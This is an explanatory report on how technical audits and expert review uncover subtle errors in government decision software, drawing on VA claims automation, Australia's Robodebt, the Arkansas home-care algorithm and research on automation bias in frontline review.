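# How technical audits and expert collaboration find subtle errors in administrative AI systems

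## How agencies use AI in decisions and who checks the results

Public agencies use software to grant benefits, pick out cases for investigation, summarise evidence and draft decisions. An administrative AI system is software that makes or informs a public agency's decisions about people or firms, whether it runs on fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model. Officials correct its obvious errors as they handle each case, but errors that look normal to them recur in every similar case until somebody examines the system or reviews past decisions. Who can find such an error depends on the kind of system and on who sees its output.

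### Four kinds of system

In the oldest and simplest kind of system, programmers write eligibility conditions into code as fixed rules, and the software applies them to the facts in an application. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, call these hand-coded systems and give the example of a rule that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months in a row. Such software can decide a claim from start to finish. Task & Purpose gives the example of a tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) that does this for some survivors' death benefits.

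A statistical score is a model's estimate, based on patterns in past cases, of how likely something is. The agency uses the score to choose whom to investigate. For example, thieves sometimes redirect a veteran's payments by changing the bank details on file. VA's Payment Redirect Fraud model identifies the changes most likely to be fraudulent and refers them to investigators, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony to Congress by the chief scientist of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

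A tool that extracts or summarises evidence searches a file and shows an official the parts that seem relevant, without making a decision or giving a score. Canada's employment department has one that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) takes this example and many others from the Canadian government's public list of its AI systems.

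Language models learn from large amounts of text to produce new text, such as draft documents and answers to questions. CANChat, a chatbot at Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, runs on such models. Several other federal bodies have adopted or adapted it.

An auditor can read fixed rules line by line, although Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules can still be more than a person can follow. Thomas warned that even the designers of generative AI, which includes language models, may not fully understand how a system arrives at its output. When Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers on AI in public administration, they found that 41% drew conclusions broader than the system under study could support. Much of the best evidence on administrative errors comes from fixed rules, and it applies to language models only where the mechanism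 is the same.

### One claim from application to payment

Veterans' claims for disability compensation are one example of where agencies use AI. VA pays this compensation monthly to people whose injury or illness began or worsened during military service, and the amount depends on a severity rating.

Software tries to read the form that begins a VA claim, and an employee takes over if it fails. At a House hearing in July 2026, the subcommittee's chairman described a veteran who had listed 14 conditions on a form he filled in with a free online tool. The tool had shifted the layout slightly, so the software flagged the form as incomplete and passed it to an employee, who entered only the first condition. A VA official replied that the automation had worked as intended and that the employee had made the mistake. When asked where VA's accuracy figures would count the 13 lost conditions, the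 official offered to find out (Office of Congressman Tom Barrett, *Barrett, VA Officials Discuss IT Modernization And Claim Processing*, 2026).

Fixed rules then sort the claims. A presentation on the US Special Operations Command website lists the conditions for sending a claim to a tool called Automated Decision Support. These include that the veteran has not previously been denied for the same diagnostic code, that the service treatment records are in the electronic folder, and that the wording of the claim suits automated processing. If a claim fails a condition, a claims processor develops it by hand.

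The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses Automated Decision Support to retrieve, extract and index medical and service data. The system might check whether a Navy veteran served within 12 nautical miles of certain areas, which can qualify the veteran for a legal presumption that an illness came from service. An employee then looks at screens indicating that "this piece has been satisfied", as a senior VA official put it in Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing, but Dems worry*. A related tool fills in parts of the memo on a veteran's exposure to toxic substances. Writing the memo by hand could take 30 to 60 minutes, a VA spokesman said in Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). The tool adds links to the source documents, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Modernization Effort Dramatically Cuts Benefits Claims Backlog*,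 so a processor can trace each entry to its source.

Information that the software leaves out is harder to trace. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) describes an automated evidence summary that carried a warning that the system did not check every source of potentially relevant medical information. Claims processors still had to search the evidence themselves.

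An employee called a rater next writes the rating decision, which states what VA decided on each issue and why. A second employee must review and authorise it before payments start. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Oversight Allowed a Senior Benefits Representative to Inaccurately Authorize Thousands* (2025) examined this step at one regional office. If somebody later asks VA to send the payments to a different bank account, VA uses the fraud model and sends its output to investigators.

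Language models have a smaller and less settled role in this sequence. Thomas reported that VA expects generative AI to do more of the document intake and classification, and even "preliminary adjudication". A VA official told the July hearing that he did not believe the department was using AI to chat with veterans. But according to Air Force Times, VA's own inventory of AI uses includes the VA.gov chatbot, which VA classes as high-impact. The discrepancy may only reflect different definitions of AI, but an auditor who relied on the official's answer would have missed the chatbot.

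### Who checks a decision

The first check is frontline review, in which the official handling a case examines it before or while making the decision. This happens in every case that reaches a human decision-maker. The official can see the system's output on screen and open the full file, but may not have time to read much of it. GAO calls an arrangement "human in the loop" when the software only recommends and a person keeps full control. The term describes who has authority and doesn't indicate whether that person catches errors.

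In quality review, the agency's own staff re-examine a selection of decisions, usually after the event, to measure or correct errors. A sampling plan determines which decisions they review, so nobody has to complain first. Reviewers can go through the whole file with a checklist, and because they handle many files, they have some chance of noticing a pattern. However, the checklist limits what they look for. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that VA's review of automated death-benefit claims was less rigorous than its review of traditional ones. VA objected to any implication that the two checklists should be identical, and the inspectors replied in the same report that they had not suggested this.

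An internal appeal starts only when the person affected asks for one. The reviewer receives a single case file and the claimant's objections, which may contain facts that no database holds. But the claimant first has to suspect a mistake. A veteran whose refusal letter gives a plausible reason may not appeal, and one who is overpaid has little reason to complain.

Courts get involved when somebody sues. A judge usually considers one person's record and the legal arguments about it, but a class action can reveal a fault that affected thousands. In 2026, VA was preparing to settle a class action over a computer system that had wrongly closed benefit appeals without telling the people who had filed them. As many as 90,000 appeals closed between 1995 and 2025 could be reopened, U.S. Medicine reported. Under the proposed settlement, VA would audit 28,558 files automatically and let nearly 65,000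 more people request a review. Because the fault was in the appeals system itself, the people best placed to complain had already done so and were waiting for an answer.

Bodies such as an inspector general or GAO carry out outside audits. An audit can start with a tip. In July 2024, a hotline allegation that an employee was "blindly" approving hundreds of rating decisions a day led to the inspector general's inquiry into authorisations. Auditors can also choose a subject themselves or take one from the legislature. They can compare thousands of decisions and examine how the software produced them. In the death-benefit review, inspectors traced the deficiencies to flaws in the automation's rules and processes, which an appeal over one letter probably would not have established. They warned that the errors would recur until VA fixed those flaws.

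A technical audit is a planned check of a system's code, data, outputs or results against a stated standard. The auditors did not make the decisions and may come from outside the agency or from a separate team within it.

### False positives, false negatives and error rates

A detection system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a case it flags when the thing it looks for is absent, and a false negative is a case it passes when that thing is present. Suppose a fraud model screens 100,000 changes of bank details. The numbers below are invented, but the share of fraudulent changes falls within VA's estimate of one to two per 1,000.

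| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent change | 120 | 30 (false negatives) | 150 |
| Genuine change | 1,000 (false positives) | 98,850 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,120 | 98,880 | 100,000 |

The error rate is the share of all cases that the model gets wrong, here 1,030 out of 100,000, or about 1%. When a system looks for something rare, this rate gives almost no indication of how useful the system is. This model misses 30 of 150 thefts, or one in five, and nearly nine out of ten of the changes it flags are legitimate. A model that never flagged anything would catch no thefts but would have a lower error rate, 0.15%.

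The same arithmetic applies to a check for wrong decisions instead of fraud. Its detection rate is the share of errors it finds. In benefit claims, where a grant counts as the positive result, a false positive is a payment to somebody who does not qualify, and a false negative is a refusal to somebody who does. Appeals mostly reveal the wrongful refusals.

Error rates also depend on the unit that the agency counts. In April 2026, VA officials told Congress that claims processing was more than 94% accurate. A congressman replied that this figure was for individual issues within claims, and that only 83.31% of whole claims were free of error. Both figures can be right. If each claim contained three issues and errors were independent, 94% accuracy on each issue would leave about 83% of claims (0.94³) entirely correct. A VA official defended the count by issue, saying it gives more detail about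 where the problems are, whereas one mistake makes a whole claim count as wrong, Government Executive reported. The figure for whole claims probably matters more to a veteran waiting for the right payment.

### How far use has gone

VA listed 40 uses of AI in 2023, 229 in 2024 and 367 in its 2025 inventory, but many of the 367 were not running. According to MeriTalk's breakdown, 138 were deployed, 21 were in pilot, 136 were still in development or acquisition, and VA had retired 72. Only 28 of the 367 involve processing government benefits, and most of those had not yet gone live. The totals also don't show how many cases each use affects, since a minor office tool counts the same as one that touches a large part of the caseload.

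VA processed a record three million compensation and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, and another 1,418,000 disability claims between the start of fiscal year 2026 and 22 March, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. The average time per claim fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in spring 2026. VA plans to extend Automated Decision Support to more conditions and types of claim. It updates the tool every six to eight weeks, by one official's estimate, so an audit that takes a year may describe software that has since changed several times.

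Robert Orifici, the VA's acting deputy chief information officer, told the July 2026 hearing that trained employees decide all disability claims and that AI and automation only support them, FedScoop reported. The automated death-benefit grants are consistent with this because they are not disability claims. But an employee who makes the final decision may still be working from evidence that software selected. A former claims rater told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support let him process more claims but was "really hit or miss", and that he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error. *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) cites other VA employees who described mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. These individual accounts cannot establish how common the errors are.

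Canada's first public register of federal AI systems, announced in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025), covers more than 400 systems at 42 institutions, some dating back to 1994. It leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found 39% of the systems in production and 44% in development. About 86% were for internal use, and 21.4% used personal information. Systems for internal use can still affect the public. For example, one model identifies Employment Insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing, and an error could leave a person with the wrong amount and no sign of the mistake. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026) adds that the government uses AI to look for possible misuse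 of the Old Age Security pension and to streamline routine, low-risk applications for work permits and passports.

The register is less informative about how anyone checks these systems. Das and colleagues found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret outputs or recognise failures, and that many list no limitations. Nearly a quarter do not specify their data practices. The government has promised a second version by the end of 2026, and a draft was under way in June, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. It has committed to a register that includes how each model was trained and what quality assurance is in place.

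## What makes an error subtle

An error is subtle when the output is wrong by the legal or factual standard that applies to it but looks normal from the information its reviewer ordinarily sees. Anyone who reads a letter granting a pension to somebody aged 214 will stop it. But a letter granting $412 a week when the law provides $431 will probably go out, because both are ordinary amounts and an official would have to redo the calculation to find the difference.

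Whether an error is subtle therefore depends on who is looking and what they can see. An official who sees only the weekly total can't tell that $412 is wrong, while a colleague with the payslips open might notice within minutes. The person who receives the letter often has the narrowest view. A household that suspects an error has only its own result to go on, according to *Exposing Error in Poverty Management Technology* (2024), a paper on auditing online tools that estimate whether people qualify for benefits. Some of these tools also erase the answers afterwards, so nobody can check them.

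An error of any size can be subtle. A wrongful refusal can cost someone their whole income and still look like any other refusal.

### Faults, inconsistency, disagreement and harsh policy

Some failures stop a case or produce something absurd, such as a blank letter or a negative payment. They do harm, but people notice them, so an agency doesn't need an audit to learn that they exist.

Random inconsistency means that similar files get different results for reasons unrelated to the facts. For example, a language model may draft two different decisions from the same file. Either draft can be wrong and still look normal, which makes the error subtle, but the error won't recur every time the same facts come up. A systematic error does recur, because it comes from the system's rules, data or model. Running the same case twice can expose inconsistency but not a wrong rule, which gives the same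 wrong answer both times.

Qualified reviewers can also disagree without either being wrong. Two raters might reasonably put the same back injury at neighbouring levels of severity. An auditor who treats every departure from their own view as an error will find too many. It is better to compare decisions with a reference judgement, which is the decision that qualified reviewers reach on the full file. The auditor also needs to know how often such reviewers disagree.

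Finally, software can apply a harsh law correctly. Australian social security law adds a 10% recovery fee to a debt when somebody fails to provide information without a reasonable excuse. Charging the fee to a person who has no excuse may be unkind, but it is not an error. If the person was in hospital, it might well be an error, but an official could not tell the two debts apart if nobody had asked about excuses. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined software that charged the fee automatically when people did not respond. The initial letters used from July 2016 warned of the fee but didn't mention the exception.

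### Six causes

Subtle errors have at least six causes, and one case can combine several.

An agency can build a wrong reading of the law into a calculation. Australia's benefits agency used a method called income apportionment, which attributed earnings to days and fortnights in which a person had not worked. The agency took the earnings from individual payslips, so the data could be accurate, but the law did not allow it to spread the earnings this way. The agency stopped using the method in 2020, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found it unlawful in 2023, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025).

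A system can also apply a correct rule to wrong data. Glenn describes a woman, Ms H, whose tax records showed that she had worked for one employer for the whole of the 2010–11 financial year. She said she had left in November 2010. When she asked for a reassessment, a compliance officer decided that she had worked the full year. The department later accepted that this was a mistake, and her debt went from A$5,874.53 to zero. Accurate data can also be unsuitable for a particular use. A correct annual income is enough for many tax purposes, but it doesn't show when in the year somebody earned the money.

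A summary can leave out the document that would have changed the decision. The VA evidence summary described earlier did not cover every source of medical information. If a missing source held the only letter from a specialist linking an illness to military service, the summary would still read as an orderly account of the file.

Another cause is a poor proxy, where the system measures something other than the legal standard. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, discusses MiDAS, a Michigan system that accused more than 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over two years without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Fraud generally means an intentional misrepresentation or omission, but MiDAS did not distinguish it from innocent mistakes. A real discrepancy between two records is weak evidence of intent, because the claimant may have lied or misread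 a form.

An output that was once correct can become wrong when the law or people's behavior changes. Suppose a legislature raises the income limit for a benefit in April, but the software keeps the old one. People whose income falls between the two limits then receive the same refusal letter that would have been correct in March. Similarly, a statistical fraud model trained on past thefts may miss thieves who have changed their methods.

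Some errors only show up across many cases. Each claim that a model selects for investigation may seem a reasonable choice, even if the model selects one group far more often than that group's record justifies. Lim (2024) describes a fairness analysis of Universal Credit, a British benefit, which indicated that an AI system was getting cases wrong by a "statistically significant" amount. This means that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the difference may still be small or lawful. Telling a significant difference from a large or unlawful one requires tests for group disparities.

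### Robodebt: correct arithmetic and false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme combined a misreading of the law with unsuitable data. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits because they had under-reported their earnings. The law tied benefits to income in each fortnight, and recipients had to report it that way, but the tax office had only totals for longer periods.

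*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), a Federal Court judgment approving a class action settlement, explains how the system handled this gap. The system divided the tax figure evenly across the fortnights of the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. If this indicated an overpayment, the system sent a letter asking the person to confirm or update the information. If the person did not explain the discrepancy by the deadline, the system treated the averaged figures as true and calculated a debt.

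Suppose somebody earns A$26,000 in the first half of a financial year, then loses their job and lives on benefits for the second half. The tax record, like Ms H's, shows the job as lasting the full year.

| Income per fortnight | Fortnights 1–13 (working) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefit) | Total for the year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

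The person truthfully reports no income while on benefit, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 every fortnight for six months. The size of the false debt depends on how fast the benefit falls as income rises. For example, a hypothetical benefit of A$500 a fortnight might fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. An income of A$1,000 would reduce it to A$50, so the system would claim that the person, who owes nothing, was overpaid A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 over the 13 fortnights.

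Checking the sums would not reveal the error, because the annual total is right, 26,000 divided by 26 is 1,000, and the averaged figures add up to the amount on the tax record. The method also gives the right answer for a person with steady pay. It fails when pay varies, and as Murphy pointed out, many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. Mr S, a security guard in Glenn's report, worked irregular shifts. He accepted the tax figure online because it was the correct annual total, and received a debt of A$3,777.43. The debt fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment and gave more detail about his income.

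The department had matched tax data against benefit records for years, but staff investigated only roughly 20,000 of the highest-risk discrepancies a year and could use legal powers to get information from employers. Under the new system, the department expected about 783,000 interventions in 2016–17, and it left people to find their own payslips, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. As a result, the file often lacked the fortnightly figures that would have exposed a false debt.

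Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS", the Department of Human Services. The false debt in the example meets that standard until the person sends in payslips, even though it is wrong from the start under the law's fortnightly standard. Glenn recognised that averaging overstated some debts and worked in other people's favour. He noted that the department had not modelled how many debts were too high or too low, and suggested that it test a sizeable sample.

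He also objected to critics who called the roughly 20% of cases that ended without a debt an error rate. In his view, the process had worked as it should, because these people had received a letter about a discrepancy and explained it. The objection is fair, but the 20% also leaves out anyone who owed nothing and never managed to explain the discrepancy, so the true error rate could have been much higher.

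People who knew the rule could see the problem with Robodebt, but a person looking at one debt notice saw a plausible amount and a genuine tax record. Murphy thought it should have been obvious to senior officials and the responsible minister that many recipients had no stable income. By the end of May 2017, a tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, Peter Whiteford, a professor who later analysed data for the official inquiry, said that when he warned about the method in 2017 he thought "they can't possibly have done that". Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, noted that the government also had legal advice that it could not lawfully base debts on averaging.

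Some of the concealment was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The Ombudsman later concluded that the system complied with the legislation. Technical tests can show reviewers more of what software does, but they cannot correct for officials who mislead reviewers about the law.

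By the time the scheme ended, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the official inquiry, concluded that the way the scheme used averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. In June 2026, Beach approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

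In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled or elderly person received through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In January 2016, the state began setting the hours with Resource Utilization Groups, a method that relied on a standard assessment. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal government had approved the new programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

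About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the cuts. Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)* records that plaintiffs in a state lawsuit alleged their hours had fallen by 43% on average. A cut does not prove an error, because a state may lawfully decide to provide less care, and software that faithfully carried out that decision would be implementing a harsh policy. Somebody had to examine the algorithm to show that the software was wrong.

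Few people at the agency seemed able to check the algorithm. *ARChoices*, a document by the claimants' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, describes 16 pages of it and reports that a director and senior staff testified that they did not understand it. According to *The Automated Administrative State*, the agency and its partners admitted under cross-examination that they had failed to detect errors that the litigants found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to detect them. Errors in this kind of software can easily pass as normal. If the software leaves out a diagnosis that should entitle someone to more care, it still produces a number of hours, and other people on the care programme will have the same number.

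Existing recipients could compare the result with what they had received before. Around 100 people went to Legal Aid in a year, and most had previously received 40 hours or more and lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. In *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a dissertation on how such disputes reach court, Gules-Guctas (2023) found that claimants saw an automated decision as an anomaly because it contradicted their past experience. People who first applied after January 2016 had no earlier figure, so the same error would probably have been much harder for them to notice.

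Two of the court rulings against the state were based on inadequate notice. In 2016, a federal judge found that the agency had not given recipients adequate notice of changes in how it determined their hours, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016). In 2018, a state judge ordered the agency to stop using the algorithm because it had adopted the algorithm without adequate public notice, the Associated Press (2018) reported. A researcher who looked only at the legal grounds for these rulings would miss the software errors.

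### What 71 court cases reveal about causes

In *How Do Algorithmic Decision‐Making Systems Used in Public Benefits Determinations Fail?*, Gules-Guctas looked for technical causes in 71 US federal and state court dockets, the courts' records of individual cases. In each case, someone contested a decision about disability, unemployment or nutrition assistance that an agency had made with an algorithm. The study therefore excludes faulty decisions that nobody challenged in court.

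Gules-Guctas found that outcomes departed from the law when errors arose in turning statutory requirements into computational logic, and attributes this to flawed data, problematic design choices and the inherent limits of the systems. Ms H's employment record is an example of flawed data, and Robodebt's use of averages is an example of a problematic design choice. One inherent limit, according to the dissertation, is that automated systems sort people into categories and cannot account for individual circumstances. Gules-Guctas argues that such errors are a problem of governance, and that agencies need to coordinate legal, organisational and technical oversight instead of troubleshooting afterwards. Robodebt supports this argument, because a programmer who tested only the arithmetic would have approved the system.

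The 71 cases can't show how often these systems make mistakes, because we can't tell from lawsuits how many decisions the systems made or how many were wrong. A case may concern one person or thousands, and it may settle before a court decides what went wrong. Like appeals, lawsuits tend to miss errors that favour the claimant or that nobody has noticed. According to the dissertation, people who suspect an error have to persist without a clear explanation of its cause, and their success depends heavily on whether they can claim a breach of due process, the right to fair procedure.

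Lawsuits are likely to under-represent the subtlest errors. Suppose Agency A makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and prints its full calculation in every letter, and ten people sue. Agency B makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 decisions but explains nothing, and two people sue. Agency A would have five times as many lawsuits as Agency B, despite having one-twentieth of its error rate.

An earlier review, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020), analysed lawsuits from the previous ten years. It has the same limitation and may well include some of the same cases, so agreement between the two would not count as independent confirmation. The 93% figure for Michigan, by contrast, came from an audit of the accusations, but it measures only the share of accusations that were wrong, not how much fraud the system missed.

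### A correct payment with inadequate reasons

Suppose software grants a widow the right monthly amount from the right date, but her letter leaves out reasons that the law requires. The letter is also an output, so the system has made an error even though the grant is correct. The error is subtle if the reviewer checks only the amount and the date. Inspectors found defective notices of this sort in VA's automated death-benefit grants.

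The widow has lost no money, but her letter doesn't give her enough information to tell whether the payment should have started earlier. Glenn argued that a decision process, automated or not, should clearly set out the findings of fact and the issues a person would need to address to challenge the decision. Without them, the next person to receive the same letter may have been paid wrongly and be unable to tell. An agency could still reasonably object that counting the widow's letter alongside wrongful refusals makes its work look worse than it is.

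A decision can also be legally defective when the amount is right. The declaration in the 2021 Robodebt judgment applies to debts that rested solely on averaged tax data, without evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant income. Someone who had earned the same income every fortnight and under-reported it could have received a debt for the correct amount, and the decision would still have been invalid.

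Counting a letter with inadequate reasons as an error changes both the error rate and the remedy. If 10 of 1,000 grants have the wrong amount and another 200 have the right amount but inadequate reasons, the error rate is 1% when only wrong amounts count and 21% when inadequate reasons count too. The 10 people need a new calculation and perhaps back pay, while the 200 need a new letter and possibly a fresh chance to appeal. If the auditor reports the two figures separately, the agency can plan both remedies and readers can decide how much weight to give the letters.

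## Why frontline review misses subtle errors

Officials who review a system's output can correct a subtle error only if they have access to the evidence that reveals it, know the standard that the output breaks, look closely at the particular case, and have the time and authority to depart from the output. To keep the fault from recurring, somebody must also report it and the agency must act on the report. These conditions matter because agencies often answer objections about software mistakes by saying that an official checks the output and makes the final decision.

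The table below follows 1,000 subtle errors through the conditions for correcting a single case. The rates are invented.

| Condition | Share of remaining errors that meet it | Errors still on course for correction |
|---|---:|---:|
| The official has the evidence that reveals the error | 60% | 600 |
| The official knows the standard | 70% | 420 |
| The official looks closely enough to notice | 50% | 210 |
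| The official has time and authority to depart from the output | 80% | 168 |

Officials correct only about 17% of the errors and let 832 through, even though none of these rates looks disastrous. Each rate covers only the cases that meet the conditions above it. For example, officials know the standard in 70% of the cases where the evidence is available, not 70% of all cases. An auditor who measured each rate across all cases and multiplied them would probably underestimate the share of errors corrected, because the conditions often go together. An experienced official, for instance, may both know the law and be more likely to open the file.

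If every official in the example looked closely, the share of errors corrected would double to about 34%. Even flawless officials could correct at most 60%, because they lack the evidence in the other 400 cases.

### What oversight policies require

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that software makes alone. The European Union's data protection law, for instance, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based "solely" on automated processing. Another 14 stress human discretion. Canada's directive, for example, requires a person to make the final decision in high-impact cases. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, but Green found that none defines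 it precisely.

Most of these policies deal almost entirely with authority. An official who approves every output without opening a file may satisfy the wording of a ban on solely automated decisions. The seven policies on meaningful involvement go further and suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information, although reviewers can't do the last of these when a relevant document is missing from the file.

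Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make flawed systems look safe. The policies also shift blame onto the staff who use the systems. After facial recognition software led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the staff who had used it, even though the chief and companies had chosen to deploy it. Green would instead require an agency, before using an algorithm, to justify its use in writing, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

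How far this applies to subtle errors depends on the task. Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence. The file doesn't contain the right answer to such a question, and a judge who overrides the model may make a worse guess. A payslip, however, can show whether somebody worked in March. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) notes that researchers have mostly found excessive reliance on software in tasks where a person could in principle know the truth, and unwarranted distrust of it in forecasting. Green's warning about harmful overrides therefore seems less relevant to a benefit calculation than the warning about over-reliance.

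### Having the evidence and knowing the standard

Software often takes over the step in which an official would have found the evidence it missed. Paul Shute, a former VA official who directed its benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and making sense of evidence took up about 86% of the time a claim was pending. VA's Automated Decision Support tool shortens this step by compiling a summary sheet. Repeating the whole search to check the sheet would use up much of the time saved, though some of the 86% was presumably spent waiting for records.

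The official also has to know what a correct decision looks like. Thomas told Congress that GAO had found gaps in how VA manages training for claims processors. In its testimony, *Statement for the Record* (2026), the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union that represents VA staff, says that VA's web-based course for raters presents too much too soon, requires trainees only to listen and does not test their understanding. The union adds that trainees from outside the department study sample cases as PDF files and cannot use the main claims system until the course is over. If this is accurate, some new raters start work with little practice in the kind of search that VA relies on them to make.

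Knowledge of the standard can also fade. Green cites research showing that when software takes over part of a task, people may lose the skills they need for the rest. An official who no longer calculates benefits by hand may eventually stop noticing that $412 should be $431.

### Looking closely

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. It leads to errors of omission, where an official fails to act because the software raised no alert, for example by overlooking an illness that the evidence summary left out. It also leads to errors of commission, where an official follows a wrong output despite contrary evidence, such as a payslip that contradicts a calculated debt.

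Experts show this bias too, according to the research Green reviews, and it persists after training and even after explicit instructions to verify the output. In one example, London police officers who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were. Earlier work that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise suggests that people rely more on software when tasks are complex or time is short, and less when they have to answer for their decisions.

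Experiments on public decisions have had more mixed results. In one series of three, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not favour the algorithm's advice over the expert's, so the experiments showed no automation bias. In the second experiment, however, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

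The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. The researchers suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination because of a recent scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. But comparing how officials respond to advice from an algorithm and from an expert can't show whether they catch wrong advice, because someone who accepted bad advice from both equally often would show no automation bias.

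*‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their own intuitive professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. This suggests that officials are more likely to question errors that surprise them than subtle errors, which will often agree with what they already expected.

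Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. In visual-search experiments, where participants look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image, they miss it more often when it seldom appears. Reviewing case files is a similar task. VA's inspector general (VA OIG) found legal errors in at least 2% of the department's automated death-benefit decisions. An official checking decisions with that error rate would see about 49 sound ones for each legal error, and after each sound one would have slightly less reason to read the next carefully. Unless an agency plants test errors in the workload, it may have little idea how closely its staff are checking.

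Language models add another difficulty because the decisions they draft include written reasons. Studies in Green's review found that explanations can increase people's trust in a recommendation even when it is wrong, and even when the explanation has nothing to do with how the algorithm works. Those studies mostly concerned predictions, but fluent reasons in the usual official format could plausibly have a similar effect. A draft can make sense even when it invents or omits a fact, so an official has to compare it with the documents to catch the error.

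Government Executive reported that in April 2026, Representative Maxine Dexter gave a House committee a VA claim document. She said it referred to Google in explaining a veteran's employability, then quoted language that appeared to her to be AI-generated. One document of uncertain origin can't show how often this happens. But if Dexter was right, someone at VA let through a passage that looked odd to an outsider, and would have been more likely to miss a better-written mistake.

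One remedy Green considers promising is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the software's suggestion. Experiments have found that this can improve joint decisions, but it also makes officials do the work twice, which may conflict with the reason for buying the software.

### Time and authority

An official who accepts an output can usually move on to the next case, while one who departs from it has to find the contrary evidence, write reasons and perhaps persuade a supervisor. Production targets make this extra work harder to fit in. AFGE gives the simplified example of a processor with a quota of eight claims in an eight-hour day. If the claims system fails for an hour, the manager should cut the quota to seven, but the union complains that managers do this inconsistently. Without the adjustment, the processor has about 52 minutes for each claim instead of 60, and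 a search for missing evidence is one of the easier things to drop.

Pressure can also weaken later checks. NOTUS's *The VA's Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to 'Egregious' Mistakes* reports a survey of attorneys at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, who prepare decisions on disputed claims. About 97% said new quotas had made factual or legal errors in the board's decisions more likely, and 93% said they no longer had time for a completely fresh review of an appeal. The attorneys' union chapter commissioned the survey, which collected opinions about errors rather than counting them. One attorney said colleagues now send a case back to the regional office as soon as they find one mistake, without reading the rest of the file. A glaring mistake can therefore keep a subtle one in the same file from being reported.

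### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

Frontline workers do sometimes correct software well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that estimated risk from administrative records and displayed a score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the screen marked the call for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

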